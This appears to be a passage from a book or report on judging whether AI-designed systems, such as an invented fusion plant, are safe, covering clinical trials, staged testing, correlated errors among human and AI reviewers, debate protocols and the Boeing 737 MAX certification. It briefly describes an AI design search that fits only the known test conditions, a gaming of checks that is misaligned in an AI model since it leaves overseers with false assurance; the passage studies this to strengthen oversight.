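The records also need to distinguish between types of failure. A shutdown controller can fail by stopping the plant needlessly or by not stopping it when it should, and a log that records only the total number of failures mixes the two. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

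### Designs that have learned the test

The other assumption is that failures do not depend on whether the product is being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had deliberately violated this assumption. Software in its diesel cars recognized the official emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test.

Optimization can produce a similar result without any intention to cheat. If an AI tries 1,000 designs that each fail 2% of the time, and tests each one 300 times, about two of them will pass every test by luck. If the developer submits one of these, the 3/*n* rule will put its failure rate below 1%. The rule is valid only for a design chosen before seeing the results.

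A search can also make real improvements that help only in the test. Suppose the AI knows that engineers will test the coils at 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 amperes, and so on up to full current, and it adjusts the supports until the coils are steady at each of those values. Because the search doesn't penalize shaking at other currents, the final design may well shake violently at 24,000. More tests at the same currents would improve the record without revealing the problem. Stanovsky and colleagues describe a talking toy that refuses every dangerous request in a safety test because they all happen to contain the word "help". It might still answer a dangerous request that doesn't contain that word.

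The assessor can restore most of a test's value by freezing the design and then drawing the test conditions at random from the whole range of expected use. A design with a 2% failure rate would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300 of 300 fresh trials by luck. If the plant contains a neural network, the engineers should also make sure the network's inputs look the same during a test as in normal operation.

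### Clinical trials

Medicine's clinical trials are the best-developed method for deciding whether to accept something that nobody can fully explain, and Tao's imagined cancer treatment would have had to pass them. Researchers assign patients to the drug or a placebo at random, so any differences between the two groups at the start, including ones nobody has thought of, are due to chance. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug. If the treated group does clearly better, the drug is very probably the reason, whatever its mechanism. Trials also begin small, and researchers can stop one that is harming people.

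The drug rentosertib is a good test case because AI was used to choose both its target and its structure. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how the company Insilico Medicine used AI to identify the enzyme TNIK as a target and generate a molecule that blocks it. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months. Animal studies followed, then a first safety trial in 78 healthy people.

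The first results in patients appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial, describes a 12-week, double-blind study of 71 patients at 22 centers. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists the four groups as 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day, and placebo. Patients kept taking their usual medicines.

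The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 in the placebo group (−116.1 to 75.6), according to AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that the gain exceeds the roughly 80 milliliters that doctors regard as the smallest important difference. But the groups had only about 18 patients each, and a rough calculation from the two intervals puts the difference between the groups between −11 and 248 milliliters, so chance could still explain it. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

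The most common harms were diarrhea and abnormal liver function. PUMCH reports each in 14.8% of patients, and both cleared up when patients stopped taking the drug. PUMCH also says there were no serious safety issues, but the researchers, quoted by Drug Discovery and Development, say more cautiously that serious treatment-related events were uncommon and about equally frequent in all groups. Most patients who dropped out because of side effects did so because of liver toxicity or diarrhea.

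Chemists can say what rentosertib blocks and where it attaches, so the drug is less opaque than the AI that produced it, but the trial's measurements would have been the same without this knowledge. The trial gives good reason to run a larger one, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received the drug in a phase 3 trial. For comparison, *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the phase 3 trial of admilparant, another new drug for the same disease, enrolled about 1,255 people and followed them for 52 weeks. A dose of 60 milligrams twice a day worked significantly better than placebo, but the result for 120 milligrams was not statistically significant.

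### What a trial can miss

The 3/*n* rule also applies to side effects. With about 18 patients on a dose, a harm that none of them suffered could still affect 15% of users. A trial the size of admilparant's has roughly 840 people on the drug. If the drug causes fatal liver damage in one user in 10,000, the chance that even one case would occur in the trial is about 8%.

The diabetes drug troglitazone went on sale in the US in 1997. In trials of about 2,500 patients, 1.9% had raised liver enzymes. Once far more people were taking it, some died of liver failure, and its maker withdrew it in 2000. The raised enzymes were a warning sign, but the trials were too small to show how serious it was.

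A trial's length matters as much as its size, since a 12-week trial cannot detect harm that takes two years to develop. Patients in trials may also differ from those who later take the drug. The rentosertib researchers call for longer trials in a larger and more varied group of patients from around the world.

A terawatt power plant lacks most of what makes drug trials work. In a trial with a thousand patients, each patient is a separate test, and a bad reaction usually harms only that person. There is only one plant, with no control to compare it with, and a bad result could harm everyone nearby.

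### Raising the power in stages

Engineers can copy the way medicine starts small. A plan for the invented plant might look like this:

| Stage | What engineers do | They continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cut the cooling of full-size coils on test stands | 3,000 discharges in varied conditions produce no failure |
| 2 | Run all the magnets at the site without fuel | Forces and temperatures stay within 5% of predictions |
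| 3 | Run the reaction at 1 gigawatt, a thousandth of full power | Six months pass with no unexplained measurement |
| 4 | Raise the power by no more than half at a time | Each step meets the same conditions as stage 3 |

If each step raises the power by at most 50%, going from one gigawatt to a thousand takes at least 18 steps, or nine years at six months each. That is slow, but doubling the power each time would still take ten steps and would leave larger gaps between the tested power levels, where something new could happen.

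The engineers should write down their predictions and stopping rules before each stage, before anyone has a disappointing result to explain away. They should stop if any measurement falls outside the predicted range, even if it is favorable. A coil that runs cooler than expected shows that the calculations are wrong, and because of the same mistake, another coil might run hotter than predicted. If the engineers change the design, they should resume testing from the earliest stage the change could affect. A regulator can write these rules into the permit.

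At every stage, the site must also be able to contain the worst accident possible at that power. Otherwise even the first stage risks the lives of people nearby, and a test without an accident would only mean that the testers had been lucky.

Each increase in the number of units in use reduces the confidence gained from earlier operation. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five self-driving vehicles for two years without an accident and then adds ten a month. The confidence horizon drops to 10 months before it recovers. If the company adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

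Those vehicles are copies working in unchanged conditions, whereas the fusion plant enters new conditions each time its power rises. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much an old record counts in a new setting. In its example, 200 clean trials in the new setting give 84.4% confidence that a vehicle is safe enough. Adding 1,000 clean trials from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9%. More old trials would hardly help, because the remaining doubt is whether the new setting is harder, and trials in the old setting can't settle that. Likewise, five years without incident at 400 gigawatts would leave much of the doubt about whether the plant is safe at 600 gigawatts.

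### When trial and error fails

Raising the power in stages is a form of trial and error, in which people build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. In a 2022 essay, Wentworth argued that people working on AI safety should concentrate on the cases where this process fails, because where it works, people will probably solve the problem anyway. It fails if people can't undo the first serious mistake or don't notice it. Both happen with his garage fusion generator, since nobody notices the danger until it is too late to recall the plans.

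Wentworth's argument is about where the worst dangers lie and doesn't address how common they are. Most engineering mistakes are visible and repairable, which is why trial and error has worked so well. An assessor who accepts his argument can still ask, for each hazard on the list, whether a smaller stage of testing would reveal it before it could do permanent damage. Such a stage would reveal an overheating coil, which can melt on a test stand without hurting anyone.

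Unnoticed mistakes are harder to catch, because people have to know what to measure. But some measurements, such as counting deaths in a drug trial, catch problems nobody has thought of. Engineers can similarly account for all the energy that enters and leaves the fusion plant. If 2% of it is missing and the instruments are accurate, something unidentified is happening, and operators should not raise the power until somebody finds out what it is.

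Some other hazards would go undetected at every stage in the table. The reaction might become unstable only above 900 gigawatts, and tests at low power would reveal little about that. Neutrons might slowly make a steel support brittle, so that it breaks in the twentieth year. Engineers can irradiate samples of the steel faster than the plant would, but they then have to show that fast damage resembles slow damage. Someone might also find a way to use the plant as a weapon. Tests of normal operation would not reveal this misuse, just as they would not reveal secretly made plutonium.

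For such hazards, the assessor can ask for a different design. If the reaction also works on a smaller scale, the developer could build a thousand one-gigawatt plants instead of one terawatt plant. An accident would involve about a thousandth of the power, and a year without accidents would provide a thousand plant-years of evidence, enough to put the yearly accident rate below 0.3% per plant. The plants would share any fault in the design, so the developer should build ten first and run them for several years before building the rest. Running ten plants would not reveal a slow fault any sooner than running one, and the brittle support would take twenty years to break in each of them.

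## Getting checks that do not share the same errors

People who check a design can miss the same faults, just as a thousand copies of one plant would share any fault in its design. Suppose reviewer A misses 10% of faulty designs and never rejects a sound one. As before, a clean review from A lowers the assumed 5% chance of a serious hidden fault to 0.52%. Reviewer B is just as accurate and also finds nothing. If B's misses are independent of A's, only 1% of faulty designs get past both, and the chance drops to 0.05%. But if B misses 70% of the faulty designs that A missed, 7% get past both, and the chance drops only to 0.37%.

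B catches 90% of faults in either case, so B's own record would not reveal the difference. What matters is how the two sets of misses overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if they are independent. If both miss rates are 10%, the joint rate is 1% plus 9% times *ρ*. The 70% case has a correlation of about 0.67. Even a correlation of 0.26 gives a joint rate of 3.3%, more than three times the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

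### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Engineers once hoped that working separately would be enough to make the versions fail independently, so that a wrong majority would be extremely rare. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested that assumption in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

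Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the faults the versions had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

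Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. If the versions had failed independently, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of inputs with two or more failures at 127.

The students made the same mistakes in geometry and arithmetic. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Every shared fault they analyzed appeared in versions from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of these faults.

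Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected. They blamed a casual development process, classroom programmers and too little testing. They also cited a UCLA experiment with six versions, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested it. UCLA's 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, developed by methods similar to UCLA's, later rejected independence as well.

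Extra versions can still improve reliability substantially. The reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single version and 0.00004 for a majority vote of three. But a rough calculation from the published failure counts suggests that the vote's failure rate would have been about 0.000001 if the versions had failed independently. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates would have overestimated the system's reliability by a factor of about forty. Bloomfield and Rushby still recommend diverse components and several layers of defense around AI parts. These results are a reason to use such layers without multiplying their failure rates.

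*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. It used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs checked the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

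Using a different company's tools often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. But voting again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three.

### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company, or built on the same base, made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

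Taking a majority vote does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. An assessor should therefore investigate every objection instead of counting votes, since only one reviewer may have noticed a fault. Swedish railway engineers did something similar in the 1980s, when they had two programs control the signals and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed.

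Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what a panel's agreement is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about this many independent votes:

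effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts less than one. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. (Some of these items divide people too, so a few of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.)

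Knowing how often each pair of checkers makes the same errors is not enough to predict how often a whole panel will fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%. Chen also asked 79 science questions with and without multiple-choice options. There were ten questions that every model got wrong without the options, and practically none with them. A safety review resembles the version without options because the reviewer has no list of possible faults to choose from.

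Shared conventions explain some of these failures. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined the six science questions, out of 198, on which four models from different families were unanimously wrong. In one, all four made the same assumption about how to count a machine's revolutions while it sped up, and answered 2,500 instead of 3,536. Four models reviewing the fusion plant could similarly share a textbook assumption about how helium flows through a coil.

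Errors overlap much less on some tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as checkers of whether an AI's work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The low overlap came partly from differences in strictness. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory. An assessor cannot infer from a general figure for language models how much two particular checkers' errors will overlap on power plants.

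### Another copy, or another company's model

The easiest second checker to arrange is another copy of the model that designed the plant. It should at least start in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the design. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared this with using another company's model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. A fresh copy of Claude found 56 of the 150 errors, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85, while two fresh copies of Claude found 64 between them. Claude did worse when it reviewed its work twice in the original conversation than when a fresh copy reviewed it once.

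The mixed pair still missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all errors but 69% of those Claude had missed. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped mainly by being the better reviewer. The counts are approximate because a program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. The program may have undercounted Claude's findings because many were in English and the answer key was in Korean.

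Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from mixing model families. They used each model's internal activity to infer whether it judged a claim true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the activity another way, that share rose slightly. By the formula above, much of the joint miss rate comes from the individual miss rates, so the assessor should not accept a much weaker checker just because another company made it.

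### Critics and debates

Developers can also train a model to criticize. OpenAI did this in 2024, partly by having people insert bugs into code for the model to find. Such critics help people notice flaws, but they also report some that don't exist.

Whether a critic helps depends on the model judging its arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model propose solutions to programming and logic problems, a critic argue that each solution was right or wrong, and a weaker model give the verdict. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the proposer, and the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong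 solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

For the fusion plant, a critic is therefore most useful when it makes claims engineers can check, for example that both discharge circuits run through the same duct.

In a full debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on this with 507 people. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, with three short turns per side. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when judges heard from a single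 AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others (51.3% before, 48.8% after). When groups of people judged the debates by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Debate did not reliably help AI judges that were weaker than the debaters. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

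The improvement among people is real but small for this purpose, since guessing between two answers is right half the time. If an assessor judged sound and faulty plants alike with 57.6% accuracy, a verdict of "safe" would lower the 5% chance of a fault only to 3.7%. Debate may be more valuable as protection against a persuasive adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream views who judged claims about COVID-19 switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of cases after hearing a single AI adviser, but in only 8.6% after a debate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which stronger advisers won more agreement from judges and made them less accurate. An assessor who reads only the designer's own safety argument faces the same risk.

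Two copies of the same model can debate only the dangers that at least one of them raises. If neither recognizes that neutrons will make a support brittle, that danger will not come up in the debate.

### People who have seen only the requirements

A human team can work from the requirements without reading the AI's explanation. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that when an AI misreads a software requirement, its program and its tests can agree with each other and both be wrong. A separate tester helps only if the tester does not pick up the same misreading, for instance from the AI's code, notes or tests. Before opening the AI's files, the team checking the fusion plant would write its own acceptance tests and work out how fast a coil must discharge.

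People's errors may also be less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But people who never meet can still make the same mistakes, as the students in the 1986 experiment did.

A separate team also inherits any error in the material it receives. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two supposedly separate checks on a satellite catalogue that used the same file of constants, so comparing them could not reveal an error in that file. Similarly, if the AI and the human team take the strength of steel from the same faulty table, their calculations will agree despite the error. A mistake in the specification will also mislead them both. Someone else therefore has to validate the specification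 and the tables. A team without an explanation of the fusion reaction can say what the reaction must never do, but may be unable to tell whether the design prevents it.

### Measuring shared misses with planted faults

At least on familiar kinds of equipment, the assessor can measure how much two checkers' errors overlap by testing both on the same planted faults. Engineers collect 200 designs they believe to be sound, covering coils, switches, cooling loops and control programs. They plant one serious fault in each of 100 designs and leave the other 100 unchanged. The checkers review all 200 without knowing which have planted faults, contacting each other or seeing the designer's explanations. The unchanged designs are necessary because a checker that rejected every design would never miss a fault.

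People outside the checkers' companies should plant the faults, keep the designs unpublished, and decide beforehand what counts as finding a fault. Song's matching program could credit a reviewer who pointed to the right line for the wrong reason, so an engineer who marks the reviews should require the checker to say what would go wrong.

If each checker misses ten of the 100 faults and their errors are independent, they should miss about one in common. If they miss seven in common, the second checker adds little. The trial is large enough to distinguish these cases, because two checkers with a true joint miss rate of 7% would jointly miss one fault or none in fewer than 1% of such trials. It is not enough to prove independence, and Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could do so for software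 with extremely low failure rates.

Gorbett and colleagues offer another test that works on the real plant, where nobody knows the right answers. The assessor first confirms that coils A and B do not drain in equal times, then asks each checker, in separate sessions, whether A drains faster than B and whether A drains more slowly than B. If both checkers say yes to both questions, they have certainly shared an error. Across their datasets, this kind of test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in models' answers. It cannot expose the rest, in which both checkers consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

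A more serious limit of planted faults is that people can only plant faults they have thought of. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of planted faults, independently. Suppose also, for illustration, that half the hidden faults in plants like this one resemble the planted ones, and that both checkers miss all the others because they are too unfamiliar. One clean review then leaves a 2.8% chance of a serious fault, and two leave 2.6%. Based on the planted-fault trial, the assessor would have expected 0.05% after two.

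Real hidden faults may also be more widely shared than planted ones. Knight and Leveson suggested that ordinary testing tends to catch mistakes that only one programmer makes and miss those that many people make. If the same is true of AI designs, the faults that survive the designer's own checks are the ones other checkers are most likely to miss.

Engineers can make the trial more realistic by including real faults that passed an earlier review and were discovered later. These should come from unpublished company records, because published faults, such as the helium leak at CERN, are probably in the model's training data. No such records exist for the new fusion reaction, so another reviewer who learned physics from the same books may add less than a measurement of the reaction at low power, which could show that the books are wrong.

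## Deciding whether to approve

Even when there are independent reviewers, an assessor learns much about a design from the company seeking permission to build it. The company writes most of the documents and usually decides which features to present as new. US regulators approved Boeing's 737 MAX airliner under these conditions in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within about two years, killing all 346 people on board.

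### What the regulator did not know about the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their position made the plane less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. In both crashes, false readings from this sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

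The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. By 2016 it had delegated 87% of that work, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Most aviation authorities delegate certification work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, concludes that heavy delegation need not compromise safety if the regulator stays involved. But it found that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS here and could not judge for itself whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate.

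Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing mentioned MCAS to the FAA in two lines of a 482-slide briefing in May 2012, presenting it as a minor modification that worked only at higher speeds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reports in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to share the result with the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of the four Boeing employees who knew about it while acting for the FAA had passed it on. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification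 and training impact".

In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's stabilizer at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who approved the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not, and that Boeing had submitted no certification documents about it.

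The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report in harsh language, but an audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports the main point. Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. One reason is that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to say which changes were significant, and Boeing did not flag MCAS (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*).

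In August 2020, the FAA listed reliance on a single sensor and repeated MCAS commands first among the safety issues in a preliminary summary of its review of the plane. HSToday reports that FAA staff judged whether the design changes complied with the rules, instead of delegating this to Boeing, before the agency finished recertifying the plane in November 2020. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which took effect that December, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. But in mid-2026 the inspector general still listed two of the audit's 14 recommendations as open, including one to update the rule on how new technology fits into existing aircraft models.

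The fusion plant's assessor should therefore have their own engineers work out what is new in the design, instead of relying on a list from the developer or its AI. They should also ask what has changed since each safety document was written. An AI could redesign a coil overnight, and the file would still hold a careful analysis of the old one. The developer's staff also need a way to report doubts directly to the assessor. In a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

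The FAA could have asked someone at Boeing how MCAS worked, but the fusion plant's developer may not be able to tell its assessor how the reaction works.

### What regulators ask for when AI has helped

The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), issued a draft framework for AI in January 2025. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Suppose a company wants a model to decide which patients in a trial can skip their weekly liver tests. The FDA's seven steps would apply to this invented case as follows:

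1. Define the question. Which patients can safely go without weekly tests?
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's exact role. It reads blood results from before the treatment, and doctors still test everyone once a month.
3. Assess the risk of using the model, which depends on how much the decision rests on it and how bad a wrong decision would be. Here the risk is high, because a missed case of liver damage could be fatal.
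4. Plan how to establish the model's credibility. The company describes the model, its data and its training, and says how it will test it, perhaps on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it isn't, the company might schedule more liver tests so that less depends on the model.

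Credibility here means trust in a model's performance in a particular role, based on evidence. The FDA wants to know how the company built the model and how well it works, but does not ask for the model's reasons for each answer. The draft also excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to the AI that designed a molecule like rentosertib. Such a molecule has to pass the same trials as any other, and the FDA can approve a drug even if nobody knows how it works.

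The framework is not binding. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide updated in October, still describes it as a draft. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that leadership turnover at the agency had made the pace of its AI plans uncertain.

Aviation regulators require more of the reasoning behind a design. An aircraft maker must test the aircraft and show what each critical system has to do, what assumptions about pilots and other systems it depends on, and how it could fail. These duties are the same whether a person or an AI produced the design. Under DO-178C, a standard that regulators accept for software, engineers must qualify a tool, which means showing that it is reliable enough, before they use it to skip a check. They do not need to qualify a tool if they fully verify what it produces. An AI that writes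 flight software could therefore be used without being qualified, provided people or qualified tools check everything it writes.

A rule the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2007 suits opaque designs well. A developer of a reactor that differs significantly from established types must show that each safety feature works, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these. There must also be enough data to assess the simulation programs the developer used. Alternatively, the developer can build and test a prototype, and the commission can impose extra conditions on its location and operation. A 2025 executive order told the commission to revise its regulations, so a developer should check the current text. The rule covers fission reactors. In 2023 the commission chose to regulate fusion machines more like particle accelerators, but it was considering machines far smaller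 than a terawatt plant.

Ships and offshore structures usually need approval from a classification society, such as the one that reviewed the AI-designed wind turbine foundation in the August 2026 study. The Norwegian society DNV has a procedure for new technology that grades each part from 1 to 4 by how unproven the technology is and how unfamiliar its application is. The fusion plant's pumps would be in category 1, its coils perhaps in category 3 and its reaction in category 4. The developer then has to analyze how the novel parts could fail and collect evidence addressing each possible failure, so most of the effort goes to the highest categories.

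| Authority | Does it ask for the reasons a design is safe? | Does it ask for evidence about the product? |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines (FDA) | Approval does not depend on knowing how a drug works | Yes, mainly from trials in patients |
| Aviation (FAA) | Yes, including requirements, assumptions and failure analysis | Yes, from ground and flight tests |
| Nuclear (US) | Yes, in a safety analysis | Yes, and a novel reactor may need a prototype |
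| Ships and offshore (DNV) | Yes, for every novel part | Yes, more of it for the more novel parts |

The reasons in the table are an engineering argument that the applicant has to defend, and they do not have to be the AI's actual thoughts. Engineers could write the argument after the AI has finished, without knowing whether the AI's stated reasoning was faithful.

That is hard if the AI gives them little information. For *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (2025), Shah, Hussein and colleagues interviewed ten engineers from industries such as aerospace, cars and medical devices who had used AI to turn written requirements into design diagrams. Nine complained that the outputs were opaque, and three had stopped using the tools. One described a diagram that left out, without warning, interactions between a car's brakes and its central controller. Some teams spent weeks checking outputs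 by hand, and one engineer's team didn't show AI-generated diagrams to outsiders because it couldn't explain them.

Ten volunteers recruited through LinkedIn can't show how common these problems are. Even in a random sample, a result of nine out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 56% to nearly 100%. The volunteers were also engineers rather than regulators, and the tools they used are now old. But one of their requests, that the AI link each part of a design to the requirement it came from, would help any assessor. Reviewers could then look for requirements the design doesn't address and parts that no requirement explains.

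### The fusion plant's safety case

Suppose the developer of the invented fusion plant has done all this, and every check so far has gone well. The safety case might look like this, with invented evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have identified the important hazards | Separate lists by the engineers and the model, plus an inventory of stored energy and toxic materials | The two lists do not share the same gaps | Hazards and misuses that nobody has thought of |
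| When cooling stops, a coil discharges without overheating | 3,000 discharges on test stands without a failure | The installed coils match the tested ones | How often both circuits fail together; the effects of aging |
| If coolant flow stays low for 0.1 seconds, the plant shuts down within two seconds | A machine-checked proof and timed tests of the valves | The sensors are accurate, and the installed program is the one in the proof | Whether a shorter dip could damage a coil |
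| The supports can carry their loads | Hand calculations and two simulators that use different methods | The figures for the materials are right | Forces that neither simulator includes |
| The steel will last twenty years | Tests on samples irradiated at high speed | Fast damage resembles slow damage | The condition of the steel in its twentieth year |
| The reaction stays stable up to one terawatt | The model's statement and its own simulation | The model is right about physics that nobody has tested | Whether the claim is true at any power |

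The first five claims have gaps, but people can see them and work on them. The last claim, about the reaction, rests only on the model's word. Since the plant is safe only if all six claims are true, nobody can be more confident in the plant's safety than in that last claim.

Suppose, for illustration, that two of the assessor's five percentage points are for a fault in the reaction and three are for faults elsewhere. If checks that would catch nine out of ten of the faults elsewhere find nothing, the chance of a serious hidden fault falls from 5% to about 2.4%. Even perfect checks there would lower it only to 2.1%. A test that would catch just half of the reaction's faults would lower the chance from 2.4% to 1.3% if it found nothing. The next month of work should go into that test, even if the engineers know much more about testing coils.

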